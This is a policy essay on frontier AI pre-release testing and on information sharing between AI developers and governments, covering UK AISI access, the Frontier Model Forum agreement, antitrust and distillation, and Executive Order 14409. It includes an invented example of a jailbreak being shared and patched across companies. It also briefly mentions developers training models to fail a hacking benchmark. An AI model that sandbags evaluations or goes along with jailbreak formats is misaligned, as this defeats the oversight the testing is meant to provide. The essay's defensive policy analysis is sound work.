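In September 2026 UK AISI lost access because of a White House request it could do little about. Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

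A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 before their release in April, so if the policy was already in place, it allowed British testing at that time.

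UK AISI is known to have missed testing Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not give it the model and said at launch that only a set of American organisations could use it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

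On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, leaving American developers free to share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By then it was too late to test Mythos 5.1 before launch.

The American position has some merit. A government that learns of a new hacking ability has good reason to repair its own systems before more people can use the model, and each additional tester is another place from which access could leak. But giving a testing institute access is much less risky than a general release, and the institute can start work while agencies are still patching. Excluding it also removes testers who had already found serious holes in both companies' safeguards. That would have been a poor tradeoff in September, when the American centre had a fraction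 of the institute's budget, no permanent head and no recent public reports.

The episode exposed UK AISI's dependence on the goodwill of foreign companies, which have more to fear from the US government than from the British government. A bigger budget cannot fix this weakness. A British law requiring access might help if the companies wanted to sell their models in Britain, but it would subject them to conflicting demands from the two governments.

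### Will companies keep cooperating?

The case for voluntary testing is that companies have their own reasons to take part. Anthropic says governments have expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how an attacker would behave. Specialists diagnosed two serious flaws in a new OpenAI product. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which suggests it doesn't regard testing as a burden.

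In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue that voluntary sharing already faces hurdles and will probably be insufficient as the drawbacks of transparency grow. They add that companies lack the commercial incentive to manage risks in the national interest. They recommend that the White House's science office work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing, to be used only if the voluntary system fails. They also call for better funding for CAISI and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

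The drawbacks of testing before release might grow for companies. A few weeks' delay matters more when a model earns more money and competitors are close behind. As models become more capable, testers are also more likely to find something that leads a government to restrict a model. The US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest models in 2026, and companies that saw this may be more cautious about what they show officials before release.

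The number of developers with announced CAISI agreements has risen so far, from two when CNAS published its report to five by the following May. The companies' motives are harder to judge, because news reports the day before the May announcement suggested that the White House was considering clearance of models before release. Some companies may value the expertise, and some may hope that cooperating will prevent a legal requirement. The latter would lose that reason to cooperate if they stopped believing a requirement was likely.

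The published successes are also easy cases, because a company wants to know about holes in its safeguards and can usually fix them at little expense. It would lose far more if a tester found that its model was too capable to release. The public record contains no example of a company holding back a model because of such a finding from a government tester. Companies welcome help with their safeguards, but that is weak evidence of how they would behave if a finding threatened a major launch.

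CNAS seems right that a government should have a compulsory scheme ready, though most of the visible breakdowns since its report have come from the government. Officials stopped the public reports, went through two directors in four months and asked companies to withhold models from an ally. A legal duty to submit models would have brought Meta into the testing, but it would not have prevented these breakdowns.

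A mandate would also be unlikely to reproduce the most useful parts of the voluntary work. A law can require a company to provide the final version of a model, with and without safeguards, a set number of days before release. It is much harder to compel engineers to meet testers every week, build special configurations for them and explain where the defences are weakest. It would be sensible to require access to the model by law and leave the engineers' help to voluntary agreement. Either way, the government would need enough testers to use the access, and a centre with $10 million a year would have trouble examining every major model from five companies, let alone from every developer.

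## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Government testers report what they find to the company whose model they tested. A jailbreak they find may also work on a competitor's model, and the competitor may never hear about it. On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its six members had agreed to tell one another about such problems.

The agreement is voluntary and covers only members, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Beforehand, the Forum spent about a year working with the members' specialists and lawyers to determine what they could share. It also tried sharing material that was already public, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

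### What members may share, and what they may do with it

The agreement covers three categories of information. The examples in the table come from the Forum, and the last column is an inference about why a company might hesitate to share it.

| Category | Examples | What else a competitor might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) | Where the sender's safeguards are weak |
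| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods, the technical traces they leave | Who has attacked the sender, and perhaps whether they got in |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to CBRN weapons, hacking or autonomous action | How far the sender's unreleased models have got |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses of shared information: threat detection, safety-related model development, incident planning, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and checks of the recipient's own systems for weaknesses. A company could therefore create synthetic training data to close a safety gap that a competitor had told it about, but it could not use the same material to improve its model's programming ability.

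The Forum also built what it calls a legal and technical architecture to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* adds that exchanges are confidential but does not specify who can see a submission or what happens to a member that misuses one.

Limits on use are probably easiest to follow for information about jailbreaks, which has few uses apart from attack and defence. They are much harder to apply to information about capabilities. If a company learns that a competitor's unreleased model can write exploits unaided, its managers cannot forget this when they plan their next release.

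### From a jailbreak to a fix at another company

In this invented example, the order of the steps is inferred from the agreement's published terms. A tester at Company A finds that its model answers dangerous biology questions when they are written in a particular format.

1. Company A confirms the finding. The format works on 40 of 50 harmful test questions.
2. Company A classifies it as a vulnerability and removes users' data and any details of its own classifiers that the other companies don't need.
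3. It sends the format through the Forum's channel, along with the test questions, the model version and the number of attempts allowed.
4. Company B tries the same 50 questions on its own model, and 20 get through. It also tries variations, because a format tuned to one model may need adjusting for another.
5. Company B generates several hundred variations and trains its classifier on most of them.
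6. It tests the new classifier on the variations it held back, and only 1 in 50 now gets through. It also runs ordinary biology questions to make sure the classifier hasn't started blocking students.
7. Company B adds the format to the standard tests for its future models and, if it chooses, tells the others what worked.

Company B's sales staff could not use the report to tell customers that Company A's model is unsafe, because that is not one of the nine permitted uses.

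If Company A sends the report before fixing its own model, staff at five other companies will know about a vulnerability in that model, but waiting leaves the other companies' models exposed for longer. The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement mention no deadline for sharing, and because the agreement is voluntary, Company A could also fix its own model and tell nobody.

### The first year

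The Frontier Model Forum reported in February that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling questions about biology and hacking whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. By May it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

These claims are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them. The Forum gave no count of reports and no example of a flaw that one company found and another fixed. One member might have supplied nearly all the reports. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but without helping attackers it could publish the number of reports in each category, how many members contributed, how long reports took to arrive and how many led to a change.

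The obvious objection to the arrangement is that competitors will leave out whatever embarrasses them. A company risks little by sharing a jailbreak that probably works on everyone's models, but it risks more by admitting that an intruder reached its model weights or that its next model is unexpectedly dangerous. CSET expected companies to be reluctant to share such information with government, and they are probably more reluctant to share it with competitors.

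The first-year record partly fits the objection. The Forum said that members had shared information in the agreed categories, but its specific examples were vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols. It did not mention a capability of concern or a successful break-in. This is weak evidence, since those examples would also be the hardest to publish. Companies sometimes volunteer bad news, as Anthropic did with its jailbreaks, but an outsider cannot conclude from a lack of reports in the Forum's channel that nothing went wrong.

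The agreement's other gap is that it covers only Forum members. In May, the Forum was still planning to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to explore what it could share with governments. SpaceXAI and all smaller developers were still outside the Forum when Just Security published *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that summer.

Some companies may also cooperate in smaller groups. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

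Each new participant makes a leak more likely and may make existing members more guarded. This matters less for jailbreaks than for capabilities, because a company needs to know about a jailbreak to fix it. The Forum could reasonably admit many companies to exchanges about jailbreaks and only a few to exchanges about capabilities.

### Sharing, reporting and response

If companies leave out embarrassing events, one remedy is to require them to report those events to an authority. The Forum accepts that reporting has a role but wants to keep it separate from information sharing. Its May brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

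| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, before anything has gone wrong | After a defined event, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
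| Usual basis | Voluntary | Legal duty | The company's own plans |

In the jailbreak example, Company A's message to the others is information sharing. If a criminal had used the jailbreak to cause serious harm, a mandatory reporting law might require Company A to notify an authority. Banning the criminal's account and blocking the jailbreak would be incident response. Notifying an authority does not block the jailbreak, and the Forum warns governments not to assume that requiring companies to report incidents gives anyone the ability to respond to them.

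The Frontier Model Forum's main worry is that sharing information could trigger reporting duties. If telling other members about near misses exposes companies to regulators, they "will rationally limit what they share", and the early warnings will stop. The Forum told a NIST workshop that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

The incentive is real, but it also gives companies that would prefer not to report a convenient argument. A law can avoid most of the problem by requiring companies to report an incident whether or not they have shared it with the Forum. A company whose model weights had been stolen, for example, could not escape the duty by keeping the theft from its competitors. Sharing would still make a regulator more likely to find out about an incident the company had failed to report. Lawmakers could protect the shared message from use as evidence without protecting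 the underlying facts.

This approach works less well for near misses, because there is no harmful event to define. The Forum recommends leaving those to voluntary channels, partly because a regulator that received reports of every anomaly might overlook the serious ones. That seems right as long as the law defines a serious incident clearly enough that companies can't relabel one as a near miss.

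### Distillation and antitrust law

Even companies that want to share information may be afraid to, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and company lawyers worry that cooperation on safety might look like such an agreement. The best-documented example of this concern involves distillation.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that developers commonly use it to create synthetic training data, and that people largely accept it in research that isn't meant to produce a commercial competitor. Adversarial distillation violates the terms of service of the teacher's developer, usually through accounts that hide the user's identity. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. If the student's developer then releases the weights,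 anyone can use those abilities without the monitoring applied to the teacher.

A distiller can hide by spreading its requests across companies and accounts. Suppose it needs 10 million answers and uses five American companies, with 20,000 accounts at each. Each company receives 2 million requests, but only 100 per account, which looks like ordinary use. If the companies shared what they knew, they might find the same networks behind accounts at all five.

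Just Security reports that CNAS suggests sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashes would let two companies find out that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other, but only if the wording was identical.

In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. In remarks quoted by Just Security, Meserole, the Forum's director, said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

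Just Security identifies several reasons for this caution. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. Sharing security information is presumably legal in many cases, but an agreement to delay or restrict releases is riskier. It could look like a restraint on output, and courts may treat such restraints as illegal without considering the reasons for them. Public safety is a weak defence even when courts consider the reasons.

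Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries, not only antitrust concerns, may limit cooperation. Companies can also use antitrust as an excuse for not sharing information, and outsiders cannot easily test that claim.

### The proposed antitrust protection

An article in Just Security proposes a narrow exemption, and members of both parties introduced a similar bill on 23 July 2026. The article is not a neutral source on the bill, because it was written by people who had developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill. Senator Adam Schiff's office also lists Google as a supporter.

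The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) defines six kinds of risk: theft or distillation by certain foreign countries, help with CBRN or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, dangerous self-improvement by AI, and vulnerability to unauthorised access. How the Act treats a joint action depends on what the companies do about such a risk.

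| Joint action | Treatment under the bill |
|---|---|
| Exchanging information or assistance | Exempt if done in good faith and exclusively for security |
| Agreeing to delay or limit a model's release, use or development | Exempt on the same terms, but only after written notice to the Justice Department |
| Exchanging information on prices or costs | Not exempt |

Recipients would also need internal controls to prevent the information from being used for other purposes. The government could still ask a court to stop an exempt action that was likely to increase the overall risk.

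Under this bill, companies could compare suspicious accounts without notifying anyone. An agreement to block the same accounts might count as limiting a model's use, which requires notice. It might also resemble a boycott, which the exemption for exchanging information does not permit.

The word "exclusively" could cause more trouble. The bill allows only an "insubstantial part" of an action to serve other purposes, and a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove its purpose in court. But stopping distillation protects a company's revenue as well as national security, so a Chinese developer or an American reseller who lost access could argue that the companies were protecting their profits. The bill might therefore offer the least certainty about distillation, which its supporters use to justify it.

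A broader exemption would have its own risks, because an agreement to hold back new models could raise prices or shut out smaller firms. The Justice Department would receive notice of such an agreement, but the bill sets no waiting period and requires no approval. The notices would be secret, so customers might not know that competitors had agreed to withhold a product.

The agencies could act sooner by issuing guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in April 2014. Guidance would tell companies how the federal government intends to enforce the law, but it would not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. For cybersecurity, Congress added a statutory exemption 20 months later.

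### Export control and public records

In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) asked for clarity on two other areas of law. One is export control, which restricts sending certain technical information abroad and can treat sharing it with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export. AI companies employ many foreign specialists and have offices overseas. A company might therefore be able to lawfully send a detailed report on how a model attacks a network to some members of a competitor's safety team but not to others.

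The other is public-records law, which lets anyone request documents held by federal agencies. A company that voluntarily gives an agency a list of its model's weaknesses needs to know whether a journalist or competitor could obtain it. Existing exemptions cover some confidential business information, but the company may not know in advance whether they will apply. The Senate bill would settle this only for notices of joint restrictions that companies send to the Justice Department, so it would not protect a jailbreak report sent to the government's AI testing centre.

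### The older model: sector centres for cyber threats

Meserole advised policymakers to build on existing channels rather than create new ones. The main precedent is the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), an organisation that collects warnings about threats to one sector, such as water or health care, and passes them to its members.

A good ISAC also explains what a warning means for its sector. In September 2026, WaterISAC passed a government advisory on distillation to water utilities two days after its release. The advisory was a long document about Chinese AI companies, and few utilities would have worked out what it meant for them. An analyst explained that the recommended measures were for AI developers, but suggested that utilities ask their AI suppliers how they detect account abuse.

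The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection, including an antitrust exemption, for sharing threat data with each other and the government. However, the law concerns conventional cybersecurity and, according to Just Security, doesn't cover the new risks from AI. It would easily cover a list of hostile network addresses, but probably not a jailbreak that produces advice on pathogens.

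The law has also lapsed several times in two years and was due to expire again on 11 December 2026, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). A House spending bill would extend it briefly. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay in renewing it to Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech.

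*Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups pressed Congress in November to extend the protections. These groups have an interest in the extension, but researchers could test their prediction by measuring whether companies shared less during the earlier lapses. A lawyer who has to check each month whether the protections are in force is likely to advise caution. The AI bill avoids this problem because it has no expiry date.

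The ISAC model may also transfer poorly to frontier AI because the Forum's members compete directly with one another. Water utilities in different cities do not compete for customers, so they can admit break-ins to one another with little commercial risk. The Forum also has only six members, so a report with the company's name removed might still be easy to trace from the AI model it describes.

### What the government sends to companies

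Intelligence agencies may know who controls the suspicious accounts that AI companies see. In April 2026, after accusing China of industrial-scale distillation, the White House promised to tell AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to Security Management. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would worry China's AI companies.

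The most detailed public result came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also described resellers known as "transfer stations" that conceal where requests come from, and software that switches to another route when a company blocks one.

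The agencies recommended watching for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less valuable, though this could harm innocent users who were wrongly suspected. Their third recommendation was to compare activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers. The Forum's members had hesitated to discuss similar information for fear of antitrust law, and none of the three agencies can promise that a competitor or a state won't sue over such sharing.

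A company could use the advisory to search its own records, but the advisory came almost two years after the first activity it describes. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused at least three of the six companies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April. Some of the dates are also confusing. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but a company searching its records would need to know whether they did.

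More sensitive intelligence has to be shared privately. On 8 December the NSA announced that it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Warnings about people could be especially valuable, because a company is unlikely to discover on its own that a job applicant or a friendly investor works for a foreign service.

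The NSA did not describe what it gives the companies or what it receives in return, so its statement could mean anything from regular warnings about named individuals to a few general briefings. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since details would help the spies. But *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (Satter, 2026) noted that the statement appeared to respond to reports that the agency was considering restrictions on cryptography research, so it was also a defence of the agency's conduct. The agency did not name the companies either, so it is unclear whether it also warns smaller developers, which have fewer security staff and are not members of the Forum.

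## Executive Order 14409: a classified test and early access for government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order gives the NSA the main say over which models need special handling before release. Its test covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

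### How a model becomes "covered"

The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, in consultation with the White House and NIST. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
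2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

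Developers do not have to do any of this. The order adds that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a company plans to give partners a covered model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. If the partners then need six weeks to search their own systems, the public would get the model in mid-November, about ten weeks after the government did. The order does not limit how long the partners can take.

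SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that an earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow down their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The cut to 30 days was a concession, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks, because the public would still wait 90 days if partners kept a model to themselves for 60.

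The order also sets no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered. Testers need access to make that decision, so some testing has to happen before the 30 days begin. In August, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is good advice because UK AISI got noticeably different results from two versions of Mythos Preview. But a nearly final version exists only shortly before launch, so testers have to work quickly or the company has to delay the launch.

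The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the scheme could also miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. Companies that take part may have to answer more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

The government is also a customer for frontier models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The order makes government access subject to rules on use and disclosure, but leaves those rules to the framework. A company would want to know whether an agency that receives a model for review may also use it for spying.

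### Defenders first

The idea of trusted partners came from the companies. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a restricted release in April, called Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models' hacking abilities than ordinary users get. The company picks the defenders in both programmes, whereas the order also gives the government a say.

The reasoning behind all three is that a model finds the same flaw whether an attacker or the software's owner runs it, so an owner who runs it first can repair the flaw before anyone exploits it. SiliconANGLE reported that by June Anthropic was saying Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found a rise in recorded flaws that spring, which also suggests that models are finding many of them.

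These figures count the flaws people found, and finding flaws is easier than getting them fixed. A software company still has to write a patch, and a hospital that uses the software is protected from the flaw only after it installs the patch. Neither figure shows how often patches were installed before the head start ended.

Defenders' head start ends when attackers get a comparable model without safeguards, most likely one they can download. If that takes four months, the low end of the lag UK AISI estimated in July, and the government keeps a model to itself for the first month, banks and power companies have three months left instead of four. The delay may well be worth it, since the government can use that month to repair its own systems and check the model.

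Small organisations may get little from early access. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A rural hospital probably has nobody who could use such a model to check its systems and act on the results. The order relies on existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded services.

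### The clearinghouse

When many organisations search with similar models, they find many of the same flaws. Suppose three banks each report 200 flaws in one open-source program. If 100 of the flaws are the same for all three banks and the rest are all different, the maintainers get 600 reports about 400 flaws. The maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, then have to work out which reports are duplicates, which are false alarms and which flaws are urgent.

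The order therefore told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to stop organisations from duplicating one another's searches for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first, and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and critical infrastructure operators.

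The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It said in a press release that GOLD EAGLE had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws from several industries. The release did not disclose the participating companies, their terms or the programme's legal authority, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the order's programmes. The number of flaws that GOLD EAGLE has helped repair would be the obvious measure of whether it works, and publishing the total would not help an attacker.

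According to Protect Democracy, GOLD EAGLE depends on liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 that, at its launch, were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official said at the time that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The Treasury had also not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, the Congressional Research Service noted in July.

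A company might also hesitate to report flaws because the NSA helps run the clearinghouse, and a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be useful to a spy agency. The order contains no rule on whether the NSA may exploit a reported flaw before a patch is ready. A public promise that it will not do so would probably bring in more reports.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them. Nvidia staff also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*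 (2026).

Even these companies do not have a copy of the text. They commented on a draft, but officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they have been working largely from memory, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September. Most smaller companies and developers of open models did not see the text, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

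Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. The sources did not know who could become a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could.

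The definition is hard to reconcile with the order, which uses a hacking benchmark to determine which models are covered. Perhaps companies are meant to use the definition to decide when to approach the government, which then uses the benchmark to determine whether the model is covered. One person told Axios that, in effect, the government expects companies to know when they have made a frontier model. That may work for the three or four leading developers, but a company just behind them could conclude in good faith that the framework does not apply to it.

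Leaving out open models is a more serious gap, because the case for checking a model before release is strongest for them. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards, but it can do neither with a model that people have already downloaded. The practical argument for the exclusion is that Chinese companies make many of the best open models and would not submit them to the NSA, so the burden would fall only on their American competitors. That is a reason to make the review of American open models quick and cheap, not to skip it.

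Pressure to publish the framework grew quickly, and several senators wrote to the administration asking about it. On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, legal basis, participants and terms. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), no agency had produced a record three weeks later, and the only one to respond substantively had said it needed more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order disclosure by the end of the month.

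On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories came from across the political spectrum, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There was still no sign of a published text by early December.

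By then the administration was also working with companies on a separate accord, which is not legally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September, and it calls for internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines on 3 December, including the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors. These auditors will examine the companies, so their audits will not show whether the NSA's benchmark is any good.

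### What has to stay secret

According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must be secret because the tests could contain classified information. Its spokesperson added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense. A good test of hacking ability would include the techniques that worry the NSA most. A foreign government that read it would learn which attacks the United States finds hard to defend against and could train its own models to carry them out. American developers could also make a public test unreliable by training a model to pass it, which would impress security firms, or to fail it to avoid a delayed launch.

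The threshold is harder to keep secret than the questions, because every decision reveals something about it. Suppose the NSA designates a model that solves 70% of a public set of hacking challenges but does not designate one that solves 55%. A company that knew both results would guess that the threshold lies between the two scores. The guess would be rough, since one score can't fully capture hacking ability, but it would improve with each new model, so the largest developers would learn the most because they submit the most models.

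These arguments do not apply to the procedure, because nobody can train a model on the submission rules, the deadlines, the limits on what officials may do with a model, or the criteria for choosing partners. The case for naming the partners is less clear, because foreign spies could use a public list to decide which companies to break into for access to an unreleased model. Protect Democracy wants the names but is not asking for the benchmark or the thresholds, and the coalition accepts in its letter that the government may have good reason to withhold some parts.

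Secrecy about the procedure also does damage. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it, and the scheme depends on volunteers. The companies that were briefed can plan their launches around rules that their smaller competitors have never seen, and the coalition warned that this could entrench the briefed companies.

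Outsiders also cannot check the decisions. Tech Policy Press contrasts the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish some of their criteria and leave records that courts or independent experts can review. Under the order, a benchmark that overrates some models and misses others could go uncorrected for years. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company cannot use it to appeal a designation it thinks is wrong, and the public has no recourse if the NSA wrongly clears a model.

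On balance, the government has a good case for keeping the benchmark secret but a weak one for keeping the rest of the framework secret. It has already shown the framework to several companies whose staff can describe it to reporters, so it has most of the drawbacks of disclosure without the benefits.

### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the NSA's work without publishing the test. It mainly objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes.

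It would bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These are non-profit organisations that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure facilities, suitable staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. The centres would assess the evaluations, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

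The second part of the proposal would have NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualifies and, if not, what it would have to change. This part seems low-risk and easy to defend, because the criteria reveal nothing about the benchmark and do not require the government to name anyone.

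The Federation concedes that independent assessment adds a step between developers and the government, which takes time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have the contracts, buildings and people. Time may be the bigger difficulty. An assessor who needed ten days with each model would use up a third of the government's 30 days or delay the launch. Assessors could avoid most of the delay by examining the benchmark itself once or twice a year and rechecking only a few decisions about particular models. This would catch a badly designed test but miss some individual errors.

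The centres are also not fully independent of the NSA, because much of their work comes from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would have no reason to favour an AI company, but they might hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark is poor. They would be better at catching honest mistakes than at resisting an agency that wanted a particular answer.

### Can a voluntary scheme be a licence?

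On paper, the order does not create a licensing scheme. Someone who needs a licence has to ask for permission, may be refused, and faces a penalty for going ahead without it. The order provides a way to ask, but it makes asking optional and contains no penalty.

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that early access under the order has become a licensing system in practice. In his view, the penalty comes from outside the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and every other developer could see what the government could do.

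His best evidence is OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI launched the model only to a small group of trusted partners, and it had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

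Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted the day GPT-5.6 launched, called the order an involuntary approval scheme in disguise. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration seemed set to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous one had.

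An article in Just Security argued that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose a permit requirement, because it would need a basis in law and the order does not invoke one. That is probably right about a formal requirement, but if a company gives in to a request, there is nothing for the courts to stop. The clause against licensing doesn't help much either, because it only limits what this part of the order authorises. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export control.

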